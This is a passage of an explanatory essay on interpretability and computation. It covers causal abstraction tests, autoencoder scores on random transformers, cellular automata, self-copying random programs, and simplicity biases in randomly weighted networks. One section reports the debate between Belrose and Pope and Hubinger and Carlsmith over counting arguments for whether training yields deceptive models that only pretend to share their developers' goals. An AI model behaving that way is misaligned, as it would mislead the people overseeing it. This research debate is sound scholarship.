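*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes this kind of test as a definition of implementing a computation. Its main example is a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both unmatched. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Earlier work found no groups of neurons that held those results separately, but rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal them. A rotation is a very restricted mapping, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Whether a network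 counts as running an algorithm can therefore depend heavily on whether the investigator restricts the mapping in this way.

### What an unrestricted mapping can find

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the mapping, the test is empty. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task passes it on every network that solves the task:

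- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Under the second assumption, the network resembles Chalmers's device with a record of its inputs. If a layer's activations identify the input, a flexible enough mapping can look up the values that any algorithm's variables would have for that input. The third assumption then ensures that there are activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The mapping can therefore contain the whole computation, as long as the network keeps different inputs distinguishable.

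Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of mapping on the matching-pairs task: individual neurons, rotations, and a reversible neural network that can bend the space of activations in complicated ways. With rotations, the natural algorithm was much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With the bending maps, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

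They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights, on naming the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, but with a bending map the algorithm fitted models of every size with 100% accuracy before any training. It fitted the smallest models less well after training. In the 410-million-weight model, an eight-layer bending map gave a near-perfect fit throughout training, although the model began to master the task only around step 3,000. Rotations gave a near-perfect fit only as the model became good at the task.

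The theorem covers more mappings than anyone can find in practice. One algorithm for the matching task copies the first object into a variable, and no mapping that Sutter and colleagues trained for it got much above 50% accuracy, probably because the mapping network was too small. When they trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names, its accuracy was low on sentences with another set. The mapping had apparently learned facts about particular names, so the 100% figure is poor evidence that untrained models track who is giving.

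Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend the broad definition, because even a contrived mapping gives real control over the network. They deny, however, that every true claim of this kind explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after more training, and a mapping unrelated to how the network works won't help them predict that. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict a model's behavior on variants of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira.

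### Readable features in random networks

A related problem affects sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, stands for a concept. To check this at scale, they have a language model read passages that activate a latent and write an explanation. They then test whether a model can use the explanation to tell words correctly highlighted as activating the latent from words highlighted wrongly.

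Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared four versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
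- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent words.

As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word. They scored 100 latents for each autoencoder. In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained one, while the control stayed near chance.

However, the random models' latents were simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, which is expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models it generally stayed low, and latents responded to one or a few specific words. A latent that responds only to the word "mango" is easy to explain, and it requires only that the random layers keep different words distinguishable. So the high scores don't show that untrained models compute anything complicated.

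The result varies across models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that such scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from chess-playing models after training. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs because its concepts are rare, and a random network may preserve that pattern. They recommend always running the same analysis on a randomized model.

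### When many algorithms pass

A network can pass even strict tests for several incompatible algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

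Méloux and colleagues first looked for subnetworks that gave the right answers on their own. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways per subnetwork to read the neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for placements in the network where the swap test succeeded every time. They found such placements for both algorithms, 159 in total.

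As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working subnetworks in its last few layers.

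These networks are an unusually hard case for the test. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few swaps for which rival algorithms could give different outputs. The last layers of the digit network received only three numbers. An addition task with hundreds of possible inputs offers many more chances to rule out wrong hypotheses. More than one explanation may also be true, since a network can hold the same value in two places. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models has to show why it would.

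One response they offer is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network, even if it isn't unique. Others are to require that an explanation account for the parts it leaves out, or that it pass several independent tests. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because a rival with one extra node is hard to dismiss just for being slightly more complex.

### Whether there is a fact to find

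Some people, including the AI researcher Nora Belrose, go further and reject the idea of objective, determinate facts about which algorithm a network implements. Belrose made this objection in a 2024 online debate with Evan Hubinger, who was defending an argument about how often training produces deceptive models and held that such an argument has to count algorithms, not functions. Belrose also denied that the relevant algorithms are objects distinct from the network, such as circuits or Turing machines, and that they can be counted.

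Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out cases such as a wall running the word processor WordStar, but that computation would still be something an observer assigns to a physical system. Chalmers agrees that observers can choose among descriptions, since most systems implement more than one automaton. But he denies that this makes the descriptions arbitrary, because whether a system satisfies a given description is an objective matter.

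Belrose's objection is strong against claims that rely on counting algorithms. If the number of algorithms in a tiny XOR network depends on the method and runs into the thousands, "most algorithms that fit the data" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what to count. The objection is much weaker against a claim about one algorithm under a stated class of mappings, because once an investigator has fixed the mapping and the swaps, they can check whether the network outputs 12.

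An analysis can also miss an algorithm that is there. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor and disable any one of them. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game and left the others working. Each transistor does a small general job, such as helping to add two bits, and a game fails if it needs that job, so the result does not show that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. The methods found plenty of structure but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

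A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a network contains no algorithm. Someone who already knew about the chip's registers, which store its working values, could have confirmed what they do by swapping their contents between two runs. But the swap test requires a good initial guess, and Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to try.

### A usable standard of evidence

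A claim that a network runs an algorithm is credible when the investigator has restricted how the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's, compared the result with random networks, and predicted the network's behavior on new inputs.

Investigators should limit how complex the mapping can be before they search for one, and the mapping should be much simpler than the algorithm it is meant to reveal. Rotations are a reasonable default, but they will miss some real cases, because small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have stored symbols in clearly non-linear ways. Investigators who allow more complex mappings need correspondingly better evidence from the other two checks.

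Rotations need those checks too. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a simple mapping can learn part of the answer. The remedy is to fit the same kind of mapping, on the same data, to a network with random weights, and to count only the difference between the two scores as evidence of something training produced.

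That comparison doesn't help when the question is what a random network itself contains. Researchers can instead fit the mapping to a nonsense algorithm of the same size, with arbitrary values for its internal variables. If the nonsense algorithm fits equally well, the mapping is performing the computation, not the network. Hewitt and Liang introduced a similar control for probing in 2019.

Testing on new inputs is the hardest check to pass by accident. For the three-number network, one could fit the mapping on some combinations of numbers and test it on others. Success would show that the mapping holds beyond the examples used to fit it. To support a claim about a general procedure, the algorithm should also predict which unfamiliar inputs the network will handle correctly and which it won't. Some algorithms recovered from networks trained on exact tasks meet this standard.

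Showing that a network runs a primality test is much harder if the test never affects the output. Swapping values inside the test doesn't change the network's answer, so distributed alignment search, which uses the output to fit its mapping, gets no signal. An investigator would have to change an early step, such as the remainder after division by 7, and check that later internal steps change as the primality test requires. If the mapping is unrestricted, even this check could succeed in a network that only stores its input.

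## How common complex computation is in cellular automata and random programs

The argument's second premise is that a typical setting of a universal substrate has a fair chance of running the computations the substrate can express. This premise is easiest to test in systems that have not been trained. Cellular automata and short random programs are good test cases because researchers can run and observe huge numbers of them.

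A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once by the same rule. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. This is Rule 110, named after the number that its outputs spell in binary:

| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
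|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From a single 1 in a row of 0s, the rule produces 11, then 111, 1101 and 11111, growing to the left.

### A universal rule and its starting rows

Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal, and Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Cook used small patterns that travel through a background that repeats every 14 cells, and arranged them to simulate a cyclic tag system. A cyclic tag system is a simple universal machine with a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of other strings. At each step, it deletes the first symbol of its string, adds the current list entry to the end if that symbol was a 1, and moves to the next entry.

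In Rule 110, stationary patterns represent the string, the list entries arrive from the right, and regular pulses from the left turn new symbols into stationary ones. The spacing must be exact. Cook's later paper, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009), shows how to translate any Turing machine into a starting row from which the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the machine halts.

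A random starting row also produces patterns that travel and collide, but nothing arranges them into a string, a list and a clock, so the run doesn't compute anything recognizable. One could still invent a mapping under which it does, as Putnam did for his rock. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) rules out such mappings by requiring the translation into and out of the automaton to be computationally simpler than the computation it reveals, and shows that Rule 110 is universal even under this requirement.

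### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram proposes that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple perform computations of equivalent sophistication. He calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence. Of the 256 simplest cellular automaton rules, he counts Rule 110 and three close relatives as known to be universal, and he strongly suspects that a fair fraction of the others are too.

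Some results support the view that universality is common among cellular automaton rules. *On Local Symmetries And Universality In Cellular Automata* (2009) proves that, for certain symmetric families, the probability that a randomly drawn rule can simulate every other cellular automaton approaches 1 as the rules get larger. Whether Rule 110 can do this was an open problem in *Intrinsically Universal Cellular Automata* (2009). *Cross-boundary Behavioural Reprogrammability Reveals Evidence of Pervasive Universality* (2015) reports a computer search in which almost all the rules of one larger class could imitate rules with a different type of behavior. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that those rules are universal.

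These results suggest that universal substrates are common, but they don't show how many starting rows make a universal rule do anything useful. Wolfram acknowledges that universality means only that someone could choose a starting row that leads to a sophisticated computation. He tries to close this gap with his Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which complex-looking behavior is almost always equally sophisticated, even from simple starting rows. But the principle is a conjecture, and a computation can be equally sophisticated without solving a useful problem.

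Wolfram also suspects that the pattern produced by another rule, Rule 30, contains essentially every possible computation somewhere, though finding a particular one may be impractical. If the pattern is as irregular as coin flips, a given long program is as rare in it as in random bits, so its presence somewhere in the pattern would not make it likely to appear in a network of any physically possible size.

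### Wolfram's account of machine learning

In August 2024 Wolfram applied these ideas to neural networks in an essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* He argues that training picks out computations that are "already out there" and happen to give the right results, rather than building structured mechanisms.

Wolfram's evidence comes from simplified models he calls rule arrays, which resemble cellular automata except that each cell can use a different rule at each step, chosen from a small set such as Rules 4 and 146. These choices act as the network's weights. To train the array, Wolfram changes one choice at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. One experiment sought a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The search succeeded repeatedly, usually with a different and messy-looking solution. A person can solve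 the problem by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place, but the search normally missed that solution. Another array learned a simple numerical function after 50,000 attempted changes.

Wolfram attributes the success to computational irreducibility, his term for processes that nobody can predict faster than by running them step by step. He argues that such processes are so common and varied that some will fit almost any goal, and that their effective randomness keeps the search from getting stuck.

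The main objection is that complex behavior need not implement a usable algorithm. The goal of dying out after 50 steps concerns only one starting row. Many arrays can meet it by accident, and it doesn't require a general procedure. Wolfram's arrays also learned Boolean functions of three inputs, but these have only eight cases, few enough for a lookup table. A primality test has to be right about many numbers, including ones that weren't used to select it, and complex behavior has no general tendency to achieve that.

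Wolfram accepts a version of this limit. He thinks many goals in mathematics and exact science are irreducible computations. A system can reach such a goal only with an irreducible process that closely matches it, and he expects larger pieces of such computation to be harder to assemble by small changes.

His claim that training finds no structured mechanisms is also too strong. He relies heavily on pictures that look disorderly, but a working microprocessor can look disorderly too. The small transformer that learned a trigonometric method for modular addition is a clear counterexample. Still, he may be right that many solutions are messy. If so, trained networks contain plenty of complicated activity that no designer planned. That is a much weaker conclusion than saying they contain unrelated algorithms.

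### The edge of chaos

Older research tried to identify which rules are good at computing. In the 1980s Christopher Langton described rules by a number λ, which for cells with two values is the fraction of entries in the rule's table that produce a 1. Rules with λ near 0 usually settle down quickly. As λ rises towards 1/2, average behavior becomes periodic, then complex, with long-lived irregular patterns, and finally chaotic. Langton proposed that rules capable of complex computation, including universal ones, are most likely to lie near the transition to chaos. Computation requires both storing and transmitting information, and he expected rules on the ordered side of the transition to transmit too little and rules on the chaotic side to be too unstable to store it.

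Norman Packard tested this in 1988 by evolving rules to perform a task. Each cell's next state depended on its own state and those of three neighbors on either side, so a rule had 128 entries. The automaton had to turn every cell to 1 if more than half of them started as 1s, and every cell to 0 otherwise. In each generation, Packard kept the better rules and replaced the others with recombined and mutated copies. After 100 generations the rules had gathered around λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83, close to the two values where he had located the transition. There are two because swapping 0s and 1s turns λ into 1 − λ. He concluded that evolution favors rules near the edge of chaos when it selects for computation.

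Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, could not reproduce Packard's result. In 30 runs with 100 rules each, the final populations gathered around λ = 0.43 and λ = 0.57, with no rules in the critical regions. Values near 1/2 would be expected because the task treats 0s and 1s alike, so a rule that strongly favours either one will misjudge some starting rows. When the researchers turned selection off, mutation and recombination also moved the population towards 1/2, because most possible rules are there. They did not have all of Packard's settings and never found out why their results differed. Whatever the cause, their symmetry argument shows that the task was a poor test of Langton's idea.

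The strategies the rules evolved are more relevant to neural networks than where the rules gathered. The best rules expanded large blocks of 1s (or, in other runs, 0s), which works because a row with a majority of 1s probably contains such a block. They scored up to about 0.95 on rows of 149 cells, but did significantly worse on longer rows. A hand-designed rule that compares ever larger neighborhoods scored about 0.98 and did roughly as well on longer rows. The space of $2^{128}$ rules available to selection included this more general procedure, but selection found the useful shortcut of expanding blocks instead.

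Mitchell and colleagues also questioned how much universality matters. A natural process may be able to run any program if it starts in a specially engineered state, but this is of little importance if the process is extremely unlikely to reach that state.

### Random programs that copy themselves

Random programs are better evidence for the second premise. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) created a population of random 64-byte strings and treated each as a program. Their main language, BFF, is a variant of the minimal language Brainfuck. Only a few of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing.

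The computer repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, and runs the resulting 128 bytes as one program, with a limit on the number of steps. It then cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the population. Instructions and data share the same bytes, so a program can rewrite itself or its partner. The programs have no score or stated goal, yet in 40% of runs, programs that copy themselves over their partners took over the population within about 16,000 rounds. This could happen even without random mutations. Self-copying programs also arose in versions based on Forth, another programming language, and on the instruction set of the Z80, a 1970s processor.

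The 2024 experiments detected replicators by their takeover, when the population suddenly became much easier to compress. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, separated the takeover from the first appearance. Their test runs a program next to random noise, then runs the copy next to fresh noise, and so on for five generations. It repeats this several times and checks how many bytes survive in the same positions. They counted how many programs they had to test, on average, to find the first replicator:

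| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Pairs interacting as in *Computational Life* | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps by making it easier for the program to start reading and writing exactly one program length apart. Gradual mutation also worked. With the last mixture of bytes and a 1 in 200 chance of changing each byte per round, the average was 1.9 million programs, still fewer than with interaction.

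So some short general procedures turn up in random programs without selection. One in 29 million is rare, but a computer can test that many programs. The rate also depends greatly on how the programs are drawn. The best mixture of bytes produced replicators about 300 times as often as the uniform one. A claim about "typical" settings therefore needs to specify a distribution, which for neural networks is the distribution the random weights are drawn from.

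### Why SUBLEQ produced no replicators

*Computational Life* also reports experiments with SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a given place if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ is universal given unlimited memory. The researchers wrote a replicator in it by hand, but none arose in their runs.

BFF and SUBLEQ are both universal, so universality can't explain the difference. Universality doesn't even guarantee that replication is possible. Cotler and colleagues constructed a universal cellular automaton in which moving heads compute like Turing machines. Each head marks the cells it visits and halts when it meets another head or that head's marks. A single head can run any program, but heads can't pass information to one another, so the automaton provably can't sustain self-replication beyond trivial copying.

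The length of the shortest replicator explains much more. The handwritten SUBLEQ replicator is 60 bytes long, and one for a modified version of the language is 25 bytes long. Neither appeared by chance. In the main BFF variant that Knierim and colleagues used, a minimal copying program takes only four bytes. A given four-byte sequence appears in about one in 70 million random 64-byte strings, which is not far from the measured rate of one in 29 million. If only half of the 25 bytes had to be exactly right, the chance at any one position would be about one in $10^{30}$, and Knierim and colleagues tested $10^{10}$ programs for each mutation setting. Solomonoff's program prior would lead one to expect this steep fall in probability with length.

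The *Computational Life* team thinks that length matters but is not the only factor, and later work on the Z80 supports this. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, used 32-byte programs. The first replicators to spread filled all 32 bytes with pairs of instructions, each pair copying two bytes. Such a program would practically never appear all at once, but a shorter chain of pairs already copies part of itself, so the full replicator can probably develop in stages. A long algorithm is much easier to reach when its unfinished versions do something that helps them spread.

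### Selection without a stated goal

Once a replicator exists, selection acts on the population even though no researcher scores the programs, because programs that copy themselves overwrite those that don't. Knierim and colleagues found that limiting how far programs could combine copied pieces barely delayed the first replicators but stopped them from taking over. Random variation was enough to produce a replicator, but its spread depended on interaction between programs. Ordinary training has no counterpart to this spread, because a network's weights don't copy themselves over other weights. The 40% takeover rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often unselected algorithms would fill a trained network.

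Replication does not favor computation in general either. Cicala and colleagues divided 524,288 random programs into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to evaluate. A program that gave correct answers on three inputs was more likely to interact with others, but it still had to copy itself. As the first replicators spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because these programs used all their space for copying and overwrote the ones that could calculate. More compact replicators, which left room for other code, later replaced them. This happened even without the tasks, because the compact replicators survived mutations better, but it happened much faster with them.

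Programs that both copied themselves and evaluated polynomials then became common. But isolated populations rewarded for evaluating a single complex polynomial consistently failed, even when they received credit for partial progress. Populations succeeded reliably only when their programs occasionally interacted with programs from groups with other tasks, which let them build on solutions to easier polynomials.

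## What functions random weights compute

Researchers can sample neural networks the way they sample random programs. By drawing millions of weight settings and recording what each network computes, they can test directly whether typical weights produce a sizable share of the computations the substrate can express. Many arguments about networks are based on counting possible computations instead of on this test.

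### Counting possible functions

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize the counting argument that training will probably produce systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, because a wider range of such systems would score well. They parody it with an argument about addition. A network that adds two four-digit numbers can receive 100 million different pairs, and there are 19,999 possible sums, so there are $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ possible functions. Training on 992 examples fixes only those 992 answers. If every function that fits the examples were equally likely, a trained network would solve a new problem about once in 19,999 attempts, but networks trained on this task do generalize to new problems.

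Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a second set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalized well. Ordinary training could have ended at weights like these but almost never does.

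Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to one meter. If all edge lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes have edges under 50 centimeters. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do.

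Evan Hubinger objected that the parody counts functions instead of algorithms. In his example, a learner sees some points on a straight line. Only one function is the line, while a great many others fit the points and do anything at all elsewhere. But a great many programs compute the line, because a program can also contain comments and unused code. Suppose that programs are strings of 1,000 bits, and that a program for the line needs 100 of them while a list of the points needs 500. Then $2^{900}$ strings begin with the line program and only $2^{500}$ begin with the list, even counting every way the learner could behave elsewhere. In a later comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes similarly argued that simpler specifications leave more bits free, so counting programs is nearly the same as preferring simple ones.

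One of the essay's authors saw no reason to expect this argument about Turing machines to apply to neural networks. A critic in the same discussion added that nobody understood weight settings well enough to count them either.

Joe Carlsmith, whose report on deceptive AI was the essay's main target, defended a more modest use of counting. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think he quite likely ate Chinese food. Carlsmith accepted that, before the evidence came in, the same reasoning would have given substantial weight to the prediction that networks merely memorize, and he thought this was reasonable at the time. He also agreed that good evidence about what training prefers can quickly outweigh the count.

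Hubinger is right that functions are the wrong thing to count, and Carlsmith is right that a count is at most a starting point. Even if many weight settings could perform a computation, neither reply justifies concluding directly that a typical setting does. That conclusion requires a probability for each setting. In an untrained network, the designers choose those probabilities, so there is no need to guess them.

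### The prior over functions

A network's prior over functions is the probability of each function when the weights are drawn at random:

$$P(f) = \Pr(\text{a network with randomly drawn weights computes } f).$$

Different weight settings often compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the output. A function has a high prior probability if a large share of the weight settings compute it.

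Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this prior for a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs can form 128 patterns, so a function is a list of 128 binary answers, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) such lists. After checking that the network could express almost all of these functions, they sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

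Some functions appeared repeatedly in the ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in a billion billion. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common appeared roughly once in 89 draws and the thousandth once in 89,000. If this pattern continues down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws are enough to observe only the first ten or so directly. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

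To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 answers in a fixed order and applied the Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns as a file compressor does. Every high-probability function had low complexity by this measure. More probable functions also tended to have a shorter minimum logical formula. The team found a similar pattern with a different complexity measure in a four-layer image network labeling 1,000 pictures.

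This network can express nearly every function of its inputs, but random weights are strongly biased toward a tiny minority of very regular functions. The network's ability to express a function therefore doesn't mean that typical weights are likely to compute it.

### Why no complex function can be common

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a general result about procedures that turn random inputs into outputs. It sets a ceiling on each function's probability:

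$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}.$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the upper bound.

A function that random weights often produce can't be very complex, because a probable output of a short procedure has a short description. Anyone who knows the procedure can work out how likely each output is and give the most likely ones the shortest code names. An output with a probability of one in a thousand then needs a name of about ten bits. The procedure and the name together fully describe the output. Here the procedure is "draw random weights for this architecture", which is itself a short instruction.

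But a ceiling doesn't prove that there is any bias. If all $2^{128}$ functions had the same probability, $2^{-128}$, none of them would exceed it. The most complex functions would be close to the ceiling and the simple ones far below. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows only what a bias would look like if there is one, and that the evidence for a bias comes from their samples.

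The ceiling doesn't guarantee that simple functions are common either. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) examined patterns from four sources: a very basic computing machine, economic time series, the folded shapes of RNA molecules, and random polynomial curves. In all four, many simple patterns were far rarer than the ceiling allowed. For two patterns picked at random from those observed, guessing that the simpler one was more probable was right between 63% and 80% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

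A universal computer running random bits as its program guarantees every simple output a minimum probability, as in Solomonoff's program prior. Alaskandarani and Dingle point out that less powerful procedures may have no short way to produce a simple output, and some can't produce it at all.

This removes much of the support that random programs seemed to offer for the claim about typical weights, because random weights in an ordinary feedforward network come with no such guarantee. (Networks that reuse their layers may come closer to it.)

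### A perceptron with seven inputs

The simplest neural network is the perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that the perceptron has this bias and calculated part of it exactly.

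Their proof draws the sizes of the weights first and then the signs. Suppose there are two inputs, and the weights turn out to have sizes 2 and 1. Four combinations of signs are possible, all equally likely:

| Weights | Output for 00 | Output for 01 | Output for 10 | Output for 11 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2, +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +2, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
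| +2, +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each combination of signs gives a different number of 1s. Mingard and colleagues proved that this is true for any number of inputs $n$ and practically any weight sizes. So if flipping the sign of a weight doesn't change the probability of drawing that set of weights, the number of 1s among a random perceptron's $2^n$ answers is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $2^n - 1$.

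With seven inputs, each possible number of 1s has probability 1/128. Only the constant function that always outputs 0 has no 1s, so its probability is 1/128. It appears whenever all seven weights are negative, which happens with probability $2^{-7}$. If all Boolean functions of seven inputs were equally likely, its probability would be $2^{-128}$. Its actual probability is $2^{121}$, or about $3 \times 10^{36}$, times as large.

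A perceptron can compute seven functions that output 1 for exactly one pattern. Their total probability is 1/128, so they average 1/896 each. Far more functions output 1 for exactly half of the patterns, but their total probability is also 1/128. Probabilities within this larger group are very uneven, and its seven most common functions each copy one of the inputs.

Part of the gap between 1/128 and $2^{-128}$ arises because a perceptron with seven inputs can compute at most $2^{49}$ different functions, so nearly all of the $2^{128}$ Boolean functions of seven inputs have a probability of zero. XOR is one of them, so random weights never compute it even though it has a very short program.

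Limited expressive power can't fully explain the bias, though. A single hidden layer of 64 rectified linear units can express every function of seven inputs, yet a network of this kind was more biased than the perceptron in Mingard and colleagues' samples. They also proved that, for very wide networks, adding more of these layers makes the outputs more lopsided on average, with mostly 0s or mostly 1s. As the number of layers grows, the probability of each of the two constant functions approaches one half, so a very deep random network of this type almost always gives the same output for every input.

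### How the architecture sets the bias

The bias can vanish even in a perceptron if the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Flipping the sign of every input then flips the sign of the weighted sum, so the perceptron outputs 1 for exactly half of the possible inputs and can't compute a constant function. Mingard and colleagues found that adding layers quickly restores the bias.

A more important exception occurs in networks of tanh units, which turn any number into one between −1 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. With large enough weights, tiny differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are practically unrelated, a behavior physicists call chaotic. In 2019 Greg Yang and Hadi Salman reported that some networks appeared to have a uniform prior over functions. Mingard and colleagues traced this to settings deep in the chaotic range and thought that rectified linear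 units would probably not show the effect.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied many more designs. They gave each random network two inputs and plotted its output over a fine grid of points as a grayscale image. A simple function gives a smooth image, while a complex one gives something like television static. They measured how rapidly the brightness varied, what degree of polynomial was needed to reproduce the image, and how well the image compressed. These measures agreed closely.

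Virtually every random network of rectified linear units was simple, whatever its depth and however large its weights. Networks of tanh or sine units became much more complex as either increased. Several other design choices also mattered:

- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept every type of network simple at any depth.
- Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard range, removed the effect of large weights.
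- Gating, in which a network multiplies internal values by one another, made functions more complex.
- The width of the layers had no effect.

Making a network wider doesn't change the complexity of the typical function it computes with random weights, and Belrose and Pope note that wider networks usually generalize better. A counting argument would predict a more complex typical function and worse generalization, because a wider network can express more functions.

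In a transformer, attention favors complexity because it multiplies internal values together, while residual connections and layer normalization favor simplicity. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity, and that changing the components changes how complex the sequences are.

They also built a network with no preference among frequencies, whose weights were the strengths of a fixed set of waves. With random weights, it produced what looked like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but the network was practically useless because it didn't prefer any particular way of filling in the gaps between examples. This is a serious problem for the hope that typical settings of the weights will run a fair sample of everything a substrate can express. A network built to sample more evenly produced noise, and nothing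 in the experiment suggests that the noise contains algorithms.

### Rare functions and common complexity

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used the chaotic range to weaken the bias and see how this affected learning. They took a ten-layer network of tanh units with seven inputs and varied the typical size of its initial weights from 1 to 8. At size 1, the network's prior resembled that of a network of rectified linear units. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 input patterns and tested it on the other 64.

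The network with small initial weights learned simple target functions far better than the one with large weights, but both did badly on very complex targets. A hypothetical learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training examples did no better than chance, since $2^{64}$ functions fit.

Large weights reduced the network's bias toward simple functions surprisingly little. The researchers estimate that its simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. Even so, most random draws gave a complex function, because the number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as $2^K$, and the probability of each function didn't fall fast enough to offset that growth.

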